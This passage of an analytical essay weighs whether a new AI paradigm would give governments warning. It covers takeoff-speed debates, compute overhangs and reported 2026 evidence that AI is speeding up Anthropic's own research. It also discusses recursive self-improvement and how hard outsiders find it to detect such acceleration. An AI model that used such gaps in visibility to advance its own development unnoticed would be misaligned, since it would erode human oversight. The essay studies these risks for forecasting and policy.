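Christiano argued that any final system would have predecessors able to do nearly the same thing more slowly. If the final system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, some system years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have reached superintelligence first. He expected AI to speed up AI research gradually, with its impact taking about a year to double at first, rather than a few weeks.

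They also disagreed about the effect of investment. Christiano thought AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best Go players, had jumped ahead because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He said that once an industry has invested trillions, its leading teams have already taken the easy gains. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes nobody has a valuable secret, and so rules out one group spending a billion dollars on the right path before anyone else has spent a hundred million. He said inventions often come from areas with too little investment for teams' work to overlap, as the Wright brothers' airplane did.

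Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff is weaker if AGI depends on a new idea, because he says big improvements are easier to make in things that have received little money. Billions of dollars have gone into neuroscience, but Byrnes expects the missing idea to come from small experiments that attract little commercial interest, where a large jump is possible by Christiano's reasoning. The case for a gradual takeoff therefore depends on investors noticing the idea while it is still weak.

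Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, used an aircraft analogy to explain the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. For Christiano, she said, the relevant kind of AI had already made its first flight, which had no immediate effect on travel, and airlines came after decades of investment. For Yudkowsky, the first flight was still to come and would itself be the emergency. If AGI needs a new paradigm, Yudkowsky is right that the first flight is still to come, but that doesn't mean the first version would be dangerous. Carl Shulman, who also took part in the discussion, thought it would take separate bad luck for a rare algorithmic leap to happen just as AI begins to accelerate its own research. He thought such leaps were unlikely, based on historical studies of technology. Yudkowsky thought he could learn little about minds from those studies.

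Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a bet because each believed that his view already fitted the present. In November 2021 they stated odds on an AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at least at 16%. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he gave it about twice the probability that Christiano did.

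Christiano and Yudkowsky had also discussed Codex, then OpenAI's new coding model. Christiano guessed that its value might begin below $10 million a year and double annually, which would give at most about $320 million in 2026. Several coding products now earn far more. Growth was faster than he guessed, but it came through a series of products that customers could buy and compare. Yudkowsky had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap in two years would greatly surprise him, so his view was much less likely to be proved wrong. Both results are good evidence about LLMs but weaker evidence about a method that doesn't learn by imitation.

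### Mixing the new method with the old

Greenblatt's 2025 reply to Byrnes applies Christiano's argument to a new paradigm. He argues that someone will have an inefficient or partial version of the method before anyone has the complete one. Developers could combine that version with LLMs, and the combination might then continue existing trends or speed them up without a sudden jump. He expects the first powerful versions to need huge computers. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

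He also disputes the inference that a simple idea makes for a short project. The core of a modern LLM would fit in a guide of about thirty pages, but developers needed many years to turn that core into today's systems.

Much depends on whether a brain-like system could learn by imitating human text. Byrnes expects its early versions to look useless because it won't learn by imitation. Greenblatt grants that brains imitate less than LLMs do, but says engineers could change the algorithm and use 10²⁶ FLOP to train it to imitate the best data, which would make it useful earlier, at a lower level of ability.

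Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a module in Alice's brain makes her automatically repeat whatever Bob says in a given situation. He thinks the module would interfere with her understanding. Learning to *predict* what Bob would say is helpful, he added, but that is a different process. This is a fair objection to forcing a learner to copy, but it doesn't apply to gentler combinations, such as a new system that consults an LLM as a student consults a teacher. Greenblatt's case needs only one combination that works.

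Byrnes's second reply was that his argument survives if mixing in imitation produces something no better than an LLM, since he claims only that little work separates the first feat *beyond* LLMs from superintelligence. As a rough analogy, he compared LLMs to the older Go programs, which were decent, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors, which overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this analogy favours gradualism. It suggests that LLMs would automate a large part of human work first, and that the new method would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people. Byrnes had already called the analogy imperfect, but either side would struggle to find a closer one.

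Another reader argued that partial versions must be useful, because natural selection keeps only changes that help at once and so must have built the brain's algorithm from many separately useful parts. A further reply compared copying the brain to copying a steam engine. Inventors developed the engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone who takes a finished one apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position. Those who work from first principles are more like the original inventors, and should expect cruder machines along the way.

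### What could hold a working idea back

In his best challenge to the gradualists, Byrnes asked them to name a bottleneck that would keep a new method short of superintelligence but still allow impressive results.

Greenblatt named computing efficiency as a possible early weakness. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at various narrower tasks. How long it would take to close that gap depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. If the new method's efficiency improved tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess for LLMs, a 1,000-fold gap would close in three years. At twofold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, it would take about ten years, and at fiftyfold, the high end, a little under two. A young method might improve faster than a mature one, so these estimates are probably on the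 slow side.

Byrnes argued in reply to another reader that researchers will try to make the algorithm run efficiently on ordinary chips while it is still a toy, as some already do. Most of that work would be complete by the time the algorithm achieves anything impressive. This would remove some of the waste, but small experiments can't reveal all of it. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, and small tests of a new algorithm could likewise miss a weakness or a strength.

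The climb from skilled to superhuman could also cost computing power. Greenblatt estimated it from Go, using Byrnes's own comparison with AlphaZero. He measured skill in standard deviations, a unit of how widely players differ. A skilled player might stand 2 above the median, and a program far beyond any human 7.5. If a tenfold increase in training compute buys *r* standard deviations, the remaining 5.5 require

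compute multiple = 10^(5.5/*r*)

Greenblatt took *r* to be between 2 and 4, which gives a multiple between roughly 24 and 560. His own rounded estimate was 30 to 300. But he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase when AI systems match top humans in practice. If that lower rate applied throughout, the multiple would be about 38,000.

Even a 38,000-fold increase in hardware would slow progress only if the first human-level system needed a lot of hardware. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card could train such a system in a couple of weeks, a company could rent or buy 38,000 cards, and the largest companies already own more chips than that. But if human-level performance first takes most of a giant data centre, a further 30-fold increase might take years of chip production. So the dispute about speed depends heavily on how much hardware the first good version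 needs, which neither of them can yet measure.

LLMs partly answer the challenge. They did impressive things years ago, and thousands of people have worked on them since without reaching superintelligence. Few could have predicted exactly which obstacles would take longest to overcome. Byrnes would attribute the early success of LLMs to imitation. But the most successful paradigm so far turned out to have several obstacles, so the absence of a named obstacle is not strong evidence that none exists.

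Seth Herd, who spent years in a laboratory that built detailed models of the cortex, hopes that new systems will learn badly before they learn well. He doubts that anyone will work out the cortex's method all at once, and expects a lot of experimentation first. He thinks LLMs with added memory and the ability to teach themselves will probably arrive earlier, starting below human level and improving slowly. He suggests people might take the danger seriously once they saw a system learning in front of them. Herd said he may be too optimistic, and that he was pinning much of his hope for alignment on this. The possible effect on public concern is a reason to want a gradual takeoff more than evidence that one will happen.

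Jacob Cannell, who has written about the physics of computation, gives another reason to doubt a sudden leap. He argued in 2022 that the brain already works close to the physical limits of energy-efficient computing, which would leave less room for a clever design to surpass it on the same power. Other writers dispute his physics. Even if he is right, the limit would apply only to work done per unit of energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and an AI company can give its system millions, so a very capable machine could still arrive quickly.

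### LeCun's version

Byrnes expects little notice because he thinks LLMs are a dead end. LeCun agrees about LLMs but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said AGI would not arrive as a single event, with someone discovering the secret and switching on a machine. He expected gradual progress on systems that learn from video how the world works, remember, and can reason and plan at several levels of detail. He thought getting all of these to work together would take at least a decade and probably much longer.

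LeCun and Byrnes differ over how many ideas are missing. If there are several, each one that researchers add should produce a somewhat better robot or planning program, and outsiders could follow the progress. If there is only one, the other parts may achieve little until researchers find it. Hassabis lists continual learning, memory and reasoning as missing abilities, which sounds more like LeCun's account, but a single better learning method might supply all three.

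LeCun's estimate of a decade also depends on how long people take to combine the parts. If AI systems come to do much of that engineering, the same steps could happen in the same order, but much faster.

### Gradual can still be quick

Most gradualists expect a shorter transition than LeCun does. Greenblatt expects it to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Even if progress is continuous, he gives about a 15% chance that this takes less than a year and about a 60% chance that it takes less than five. The full system might not be much harder to build than the partial one, and AI would probably be improving very quickly by then.

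Davidson's measure counts what AI *could* do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Economic statistics would lag behind it, so a government that waited for them would lose part of an already short interval.

Visible progress also doesn't guarantee a response. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky gave the example of Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves that everyone could see. Regulators still moved slowly, and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. Christiano wrote in 2018 that a slow takeoff would give policymakers time to understand AI and respond, but that it would last only a few years in a fast-changing world, and that people could easily fail unless they prepared in advance.

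## The case that the largest computer owners would get there first

To use even a short warning, a government would need to know which organisations to watch. Some writers think we already know which ones. They accept that ideas matter, but argue that computing power determines who can recognise a good idea, prove that it works and put it to use. On this view, the companies with the most chips would reach AGI first, even if someone else had thought of the new idea.

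### If scaling stalls

Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that the largest computer owners would get there first. He first asks how new the new paradigm would have to be. He pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree, in which today's chatbots share a recent ancestor and AGI may be a more distant cousin. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. He notes that even LeCun, who would drop LLMs, may keep deep learning. If that is right, the companies' existing chips would suit the new method too.

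For the date, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. His figures fit a simple formula for the chance that the next advance comes within *x* years:

chance = *x* ÷ (*x* + *t*)

Nine years have passed since the Transformer, so the rule puts the chance of an equally important advance within three years at 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Someone who thinks AGI needs an advance of that size should still take the next few years seriously. But the rule uses no information about AI except a date, and the choice of date matters a great deal. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the 2024 models that reason at length before they answer. Counting from those, the chance would reach 25% in about eight months.

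His argument about warning doesn't depend on the formula. He says that new paradigms have let scaling continue after an old one stopped turning computing into results efficiently. LLMs still improve with scale, so leading companies won't risk a replacement yet. If scaling stops producing improvements, they will try the proposals they already have until one works. After the few months of confusion he expects, progress would resume where it had stopped and at the same rate. A forecaster who had extrapolated LLM scaling would get the date of AGI roughly right, though for the wrong reason.

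This works only if the companies already have the right proposal. Byrnes thinks nobody has found the core algorithm, and if he is right, the companies could try every proposal they have without success. Alexander gives no separate evidence that the search would take months, and he has only a handful of past transitions to generalise from.

### Why a large computer makes a good idea easier to see

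Computing power could also help a company notice the idea in the first place. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, attributes this advantage to scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit shows only partly in a small test.

Suppose that a new method only equals the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that its gain doubles with each tenfold increase in training compute *C*. These numbers are invented, but they show the effect:

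gain = 2^(log₁₀ *C* − 20)

| Compute used in the test | Gain the researchers see |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 (no advantage) |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 8 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 32 |

A university group working at 10²¹ FLOP would see a twofold gain. Colleagues could easily dismiss it, because people have spent years tuning the old method and a twofold advantage may disappear with proper tuning of the comparison. A company that ran the same test at 10²⁵ FLOP would see a 32-fold gain, which careless tuning is unlikely to explain. Continuing after the twofold result takes good judgement, which AI researchers call research taste, but hardly anyone would need it after the 32-fold result. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer. Someone there who built a very poor one in 2026 might get a hundredfold improvement over the LSTM instead of a thousandfold one, and would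 still know at once that it was better.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving change to the Transformer that appeared in 2019. Researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value was not obvious until models grew. Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Forethought cites research which found that filtering training data helps when computing is scarce but does harm when there is enough of it.

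*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured progress in the text-prediction stage of training to a few scale-dependent algorithms, especially the Transformer. The evidence for later training stages is weaker. Forethought thinks learning by trial and error probably depends on scale too, because a model that almost never succeeds gives the training procedure almost nothing to reinforce, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

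For the same reason, the longer companies add chips without finding such an idea, the bigger the jump when someone finds it. In Forethought's example, an idea that would bring a threefold gain today might bring a hundredfold gain if found after years of further growth in computing.

### Davidson's model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, the full report behind his shorter post, treats ideas and computing as inputs to one quantity:

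effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the quality of the training algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP and training AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10³². That is a 10,000-fold gap, though he thought anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold was plausible.

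Davidson first estimated how long people would need to cross that distance without help from AI. Effective compute would grow about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold once a company could no longer raise its share of the world's chips. At an average of roughly threefold a year, the crossing would take about eight years. He then let AI take over part of the research on chips and software, and part of the wider economy, which provides the money. That cut his best guess to five years. When he ran 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions, the median was 2.9 years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander compared this kind of progress to skiing down Mount Everest, which is also a continuous slope.

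A company's ability to reassign chips to a single training run matters most here. In 2023 Davidson estimated that the share of the world's computing used by the largest training run could still grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and that by 2030 it could grow only another 10-fold to 100-fold. If AGI turns out to be easier than expected, much of this growth will still be possible when takeoff starts, and a company could cover a large part of the distance to AGI by giving one run more of the chips that already exist. When Davidson lowered the median computing requirement for AGI from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

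The model is weak evidence about whether a new paradigm would arrive gradually, because it assumes that known methods would reach AGI with enough compute. It can represent a new algorithm only as an increase in the software term. Davidson considered sudden leaps separately and estimated about a 6% chance of a jump, somewhere around human level, equal to more than ten years of progress at earlier rates. The effect of moving chips is more useful evidence, because a company could move them regardless of where the algorithm came from.

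### Whether experiments have to be large

Scale gives the big companies an advantage in spotting ideas only if researchers can't learn the same thing from small experiments. Davidson thinks they often can, and points out that algorithmic progress didn't slow down as the largest runs became rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more than an independent researcher can get. This is a good argument that companies have an advantage over independent researchers, but many more companies than the largest would share it, because a well-funded start-up can rent a few hundred chips.

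Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers' work and computing. This measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above one, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, while at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

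They fitted two models. One counted research computing in FLOP and gave an elasticity of 2.58. The other counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models:

experiments = *x* × research compute ÷ training compute

Here *x* is the benefit of extrapolation. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, *x* is 1,000. This model's estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically distinguishable from zero. The results differ because a FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-full-size experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing throughout. They seem to have switched to computing as it got cheaper if one counts FLOP, but counting experiments instead suggests that they paid more for something they could not do without.

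Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate.

More recent work has not resolved the dispute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Davidson and people from OpenAI and Anthropic, calls the evidence mixed. It notes that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but that small experiments may still reveal little about what works at the largest scale. The companies hold the records that would help answer the question.

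### A tenfold gain across a whole fleet

If a leading company does adopt the idea, its existing chips become a hardware overhang. Suppose a company owns a million chips and uses 100,000 of them for its largest training run, while the others run experiments and serve customers. Its researchers then confirm a method with a tenfold compute-equivalent gain. These figures are hypothetical, but the last column uses an estimate from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

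| What the company does | Chips in the run | Effective compute, compared with its last run | Years of progress at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the run with the new method | 100,000 | 10 times | 1.0 |
| Gives the run half its fleet | 500,000 | 50 times | 1.7 |
| Gives the run its whole fleet | 1,000,000 | 100 times | 2.0 |
| Whole fleet, and the gain rises to 20 at that size | 1,000,000 | 200 times | 2.3 |

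If the run lasts three months, the company makes about two years of progress in that time. It buys no new chips, so anyone tracking its orders sees nothing unusual. The half-fleet case is more realistic than the whole-fleet ones, because a company that used every chip would have to shut down its products, and chips in distant data centres are hard to combine in a single run.

A new idea could also bring much more than a tenfold gain in efficiency. If AGI depends on a new idea, existing methods couldn't reach it with any practical amount of computing, so the gain can't be converted into years. The largest computer owners' advantage would then depend on how many chips the new method needs compared with how many they have. If training a human-level learner took 10,000 chips, a company with a million could train a hundred versions at once, or try one a hundred times larger.

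The chips would be just as useful after training. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, a single leading developer could use its present computing to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming running costs like today's. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers.

All this weakens Alexander's expectation that progress would resume at the old rate. He says that any leading company willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly give it enough computing to train models the size of a human brain. Such a company could jump ahead of the trend. Governments would already be watching it, but a forecast based on its past progress could be wrong by years.

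### When a small group finds it

A small group that trains with *c* chips overtakes a company whose best run used *C* chips for the same length of time only if

gain × *c* > *C*

A group with 1,000 chips would need a new method more than 100 times as efficient as the old one to surpass a company that has used the old method on 100,000 chips. A tenfold gain would give the group the equivalent of 10,000 old-method chips, a tenth of what the company has already used, so its system would probably look worse than products already on sale. Once the company learned of the method, it could apply the same gain to a hundred times as many chips.

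The improvements that small groups can easily test have so far fallen well short of a 100-fold gain. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tried several on a smaller version of GPT-2, an early LLM, with 165 million adjustable numbers. Three that work at small scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. The team tested only one size of model and measured only text prediction, so the result is weak evidence about a different kind of learner.

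Byrnes expects such a learner. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that the new paradigm will need "frighteningly little training compute", which would put the gain far above 100 on modest hardware. Large computers also might not help anyone recognise it beforehand. Scale reveals the merit of a complete method whose advantage grows with size, but it helps much less with an algorithm that lacks an essential part, which may perform as badly on a million chips as on ten.

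Alexander's own account also allows for an outsider getting there first. If the leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs are still improving, a small group could have years to work on one without competition from them. If the group published its results, the companies could catch up quickly, but only if they read and believed them. If the new idea improves on deep learning, as the Transformer did, the big companies are the most likely to use it first, whoever thinks of it. Their advantage is much less certain if the idea is a different learning algorithm that already works on a few chips.

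The Chinese company DeepSeek falls between these extremes. Export controls limited its access to the best chips, but its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 still took about 2.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 1,900 chips running for two months. Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at scale, which supports the view that a lot of computing power is necessary. But DeepSeek needed far less than the largest owners had, so a government that watched only those owners could miss the company that found the idea.

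## The case that AI systems will find the missing idea themselves

Some researchers who accept that AGI needs a new idea expect LLMs to find it. On this view, an LLM could find what would replace it without being AGI itself, if it became a good enough AI researcher, and a company can run thousands of copies at once.

This would make the warning start unusually early. People could watch AI systems take over more and more of the research before the idea is found, so *t*₂ could come before *t*₁. When a person has the idea, *t*₂ comes after *t*₁ because outsiders have nothing to see until afterwards. The early warning is useful only if outsiders can see the automation, and if automated research produces new ideas as well as faster work.

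### What the scenario assumes

AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, describes an invented company called OpenBrain that uses its own AI agents to do AI research. The agents double the pace of the company's algorithmic progress in late 2026 and triple it in January 2027. In March, thousands of automated researchers help the company find two better methods. One lets a model reason in streams of numbers instead of written words, and the other is a more efficient way to learn from long attempts at hard tasks.

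By then the agents write code better than any person, but algorithmic progress is only about four times as fast as it would be without them, because experiments still need chips and coding is only part of research. In September, an agent surpasses the best people at research, and progress becomes fifty times as fast, or about a year's worth every week. OpenBrain keeps its January agent off the market, so the public sees little of this as it happens.

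Both methods in the scenario improve LLMs. Genewein and colleagues would probably call them evolutions, since neither replaces the learning method. The scenario is therefore weak evidence that LLMs could discover a rival approach to AI.

The companies' own forecasts leave the same gap, because a model could train its successor entirely with known methods. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

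### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

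Anthropic judged the levels from internal records such as Slack messages. It found that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. No measured area had reached AL5, where an AI would identify a problem itself and then develop, test and deploy the solution.

The index measures a share of work, and the missing idea might depend on a very small share. Even for speed, the share can mislead. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster:

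speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. By the same calculation, if that were true for 55% of the work and AI made no difference to the rest, the company would move twice as fast.

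These polls deserve little weight. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called them very weak evidence because the staff answered with little effort. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation.

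Waiting for people now slows AI agents down. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic worked more hours than its staff for the first time in March 2026, but they spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Without that wait, the same sessions would take a fifth of the time. A company could get part of that gain by letting agents decide more for themselves, with no new model or data centre for outsiders to notice.

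### How much faster the models improve

METR took a more direct measurement by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

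| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the technical report on its model Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, in the technical report on its model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, from Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

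METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current increase in pace to AI, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

The doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports two more of METR's caveats, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow starting period would make ordinary progress look like an acceleration.

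The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts Anthropic's result several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario's timeline. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The comparison is rough, because the scenario counts only algorithmic progress and METR measured all progress. If growing compute had supplied half of the earlier progress and kept growing at the same rate, everything else would have had to go three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Anthropic would then be even further ahead of the scenario.

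Anyone who looked only at released models could have missed the acceleration. As thezvi points out, those models are consistent with Mythos being a big step and the pace otherwise staying the same. The acceleration became clear once METR added unreleased models, some of which had finished training only that autumn. Greenblatt, who follows the field closely, had expected a speedup of just 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

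### New concepts or faster execution

A doubled pace could come entirely from doing familiar research faster. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that such contributions will soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a post in which Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could increase further.

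Scientists outside the laboratories also use AI more for execution than for ideas. Anthropic studied 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*. Researchers spend 7.1% of their working time developing ideas and hypotheses, but this work made up only 4.2% of sessions in Anthropic's general products and 2.1% in Claude Code, its programming tool. Data analysis takes 27.6% of their time and made up 33.7% and 48.1% of sessions. These figures are better evidence of what scientists ask for than of what the model can do, and a good idea may need only one session.

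Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* described the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short. A workshop had accepted the first fully AI-generated paper, by a system from Sakana AI, but workshops are much easier to publish in than main conferences. The report covers 2025, so it predates the Riemann proof, though a person still chose the approach for that proof.

AI may also be getting better at judging which research to try. gentic.news gives a second-hand account of an Anthropic test in which models chose the next step in research sessions. The best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If the account is accurate, it is evidence that people are not the only ones who can judge what to try. But the models were choosing within projects that people had already started, and the missing idea may belong to a project that nobody at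 a leading company would start.

Research agents do best when something scores their work. In the same account, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap in a safety experiment, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. But the search for a new learning algorithm may have no useful score. If Byrnes is right that the parts of a brain-like system look useless until nearly all of them are in place, an agent that keeps only what raises a benchmark score would discard them, as people do now.

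A company can run many agents at once. About 30,000 were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A company could assign a few hundred to testing neglected proposals from the research literature, including ones that no ambitious researcher would spend a year on. This would help most if the missing idea is already in a paper that nobody has followed up. It would help much less if the agents had to judge an incomplete theory that scores badly in every test they can run.

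Automated researchers would also need chips for their tests. Forethought cites an estimate that algorithms for the text-prediction stage became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, but only 155 times as efficient when measured at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might therefore make slower progress than the historical record suggests. Forethought adds that much larger computers could allow researchers to test kinds of algorithm that nobody can usefully test today, so the same evidence could support a forecast of faster progress.

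### Byrnes's two replies

Byrnes gives two answers to this position in *Foom & Doom 1*. The first is that the prediction is wrong. He thinks LLMs will probably help people find the new paradigm, but he doesn't expect that help to be fundamentally different from the help researchers already get from PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks), Google and online archives of research papers.

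Byrnes's comparison of LLMs to a software library has aged badly, because a library can't complete most of a research task from a general instruction. But his claim about who will find the missing idea could still be right, since METR measured faster improvement of LLMs on well-specified tasks and he is talking about discovering a new approach. Evidence against him would be a case in which agents proposed a learning method outside the LLM family, persisted through poor early results and made it work.

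His second answer is that he may not care whether LLMs or people find the new paradigm. He worries mainly about the AI that comes after the shift, which would learn differently and be harder to align. A paradigm that LLMs discovered almost unaided would be just as different from LLMs as one that people discovered. He sees the period before the shift as a smaller problem, and one that most alignment researchers already work on.

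This is a good reason to prepare for the new design, but it doesn't remove the earlier warning. If AI systems must become very good researchers before they can find the idea, governments would see something important happening before the discovery, even without knowing what it would be. But the systems might not need to become that good. Thousands of mediocre agents could find the right method by trying enough things, and superhuman research would then become visible only after the discovery.

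### Seeing it from outside

A few companies hold nearly all the evidence about the automation of AI development. Anthropic, one of those companies, argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up this work. Similarly, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases and may be unable to detect or rule out an extreme acceleration in advance. It said that disclosure requirements might reduce this reliance on voluntary releases.

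METR had far better access than most outsiders, but the public still can't check its conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that describing what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap. That reason is plausible, and it would apply even more strongly to a new paradigm, because a company has a better case for hiding a more important discovery.

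People had agreed in advance on a sign to watch for, but they still disagreed about whether it had appeared. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra, who now works there, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy.

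Automation could also shorten the time after the discovery. Take the earlier example, which left one year of usable notice, and suppose AI doubles the speed of the research. The six years from discovery to danger become three and the two hidden years become one, but the argument still takes three, because regulators don't get faster when laboratories do:

3 − 1 − 3 = −1

They would accept the evidence a year too late. Real development wouldn't speed up so evenly, because agents can't easily shorten the time it takes to build data centres and test products. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and isn't confident.

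A government could avoid the shortfall by starting the argument when it sees research being automated, without waiting for the new idea. It would run a real risk of a false alarm, because LLMs could keep speeding up work on LLMs for years without finding a replacement. It would also have to look beyond Anthropic, the only company METR's assessment covers. A less open company could automate its research just as far without telling anyone, and a small group that found the idea with a rented LLM would barely affect any of these measures.

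## How much computing a human-level learner would need

Whether a small group could find the missing idea and use it unnoticed depends partly on how many chips the idea needs. Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough, while Greenblatt expects the first powerful systems to need huge computers. Nobody can measure the needs of an undiscovered algorithm, so both reason from the human brain, the only system known to learn as well as a person. Epoch AI describes the brain's role in such estimates as a "proof of concept". The amount of computing the brain uses would be enough for anyone with the right program and chips that can do the brain's kind of work.

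### What a brain computes in a second

The estimates begin with the brain's speed in FLOP per second. A GPU of the kind AI companies buy for their data centres performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating the brain's speed.

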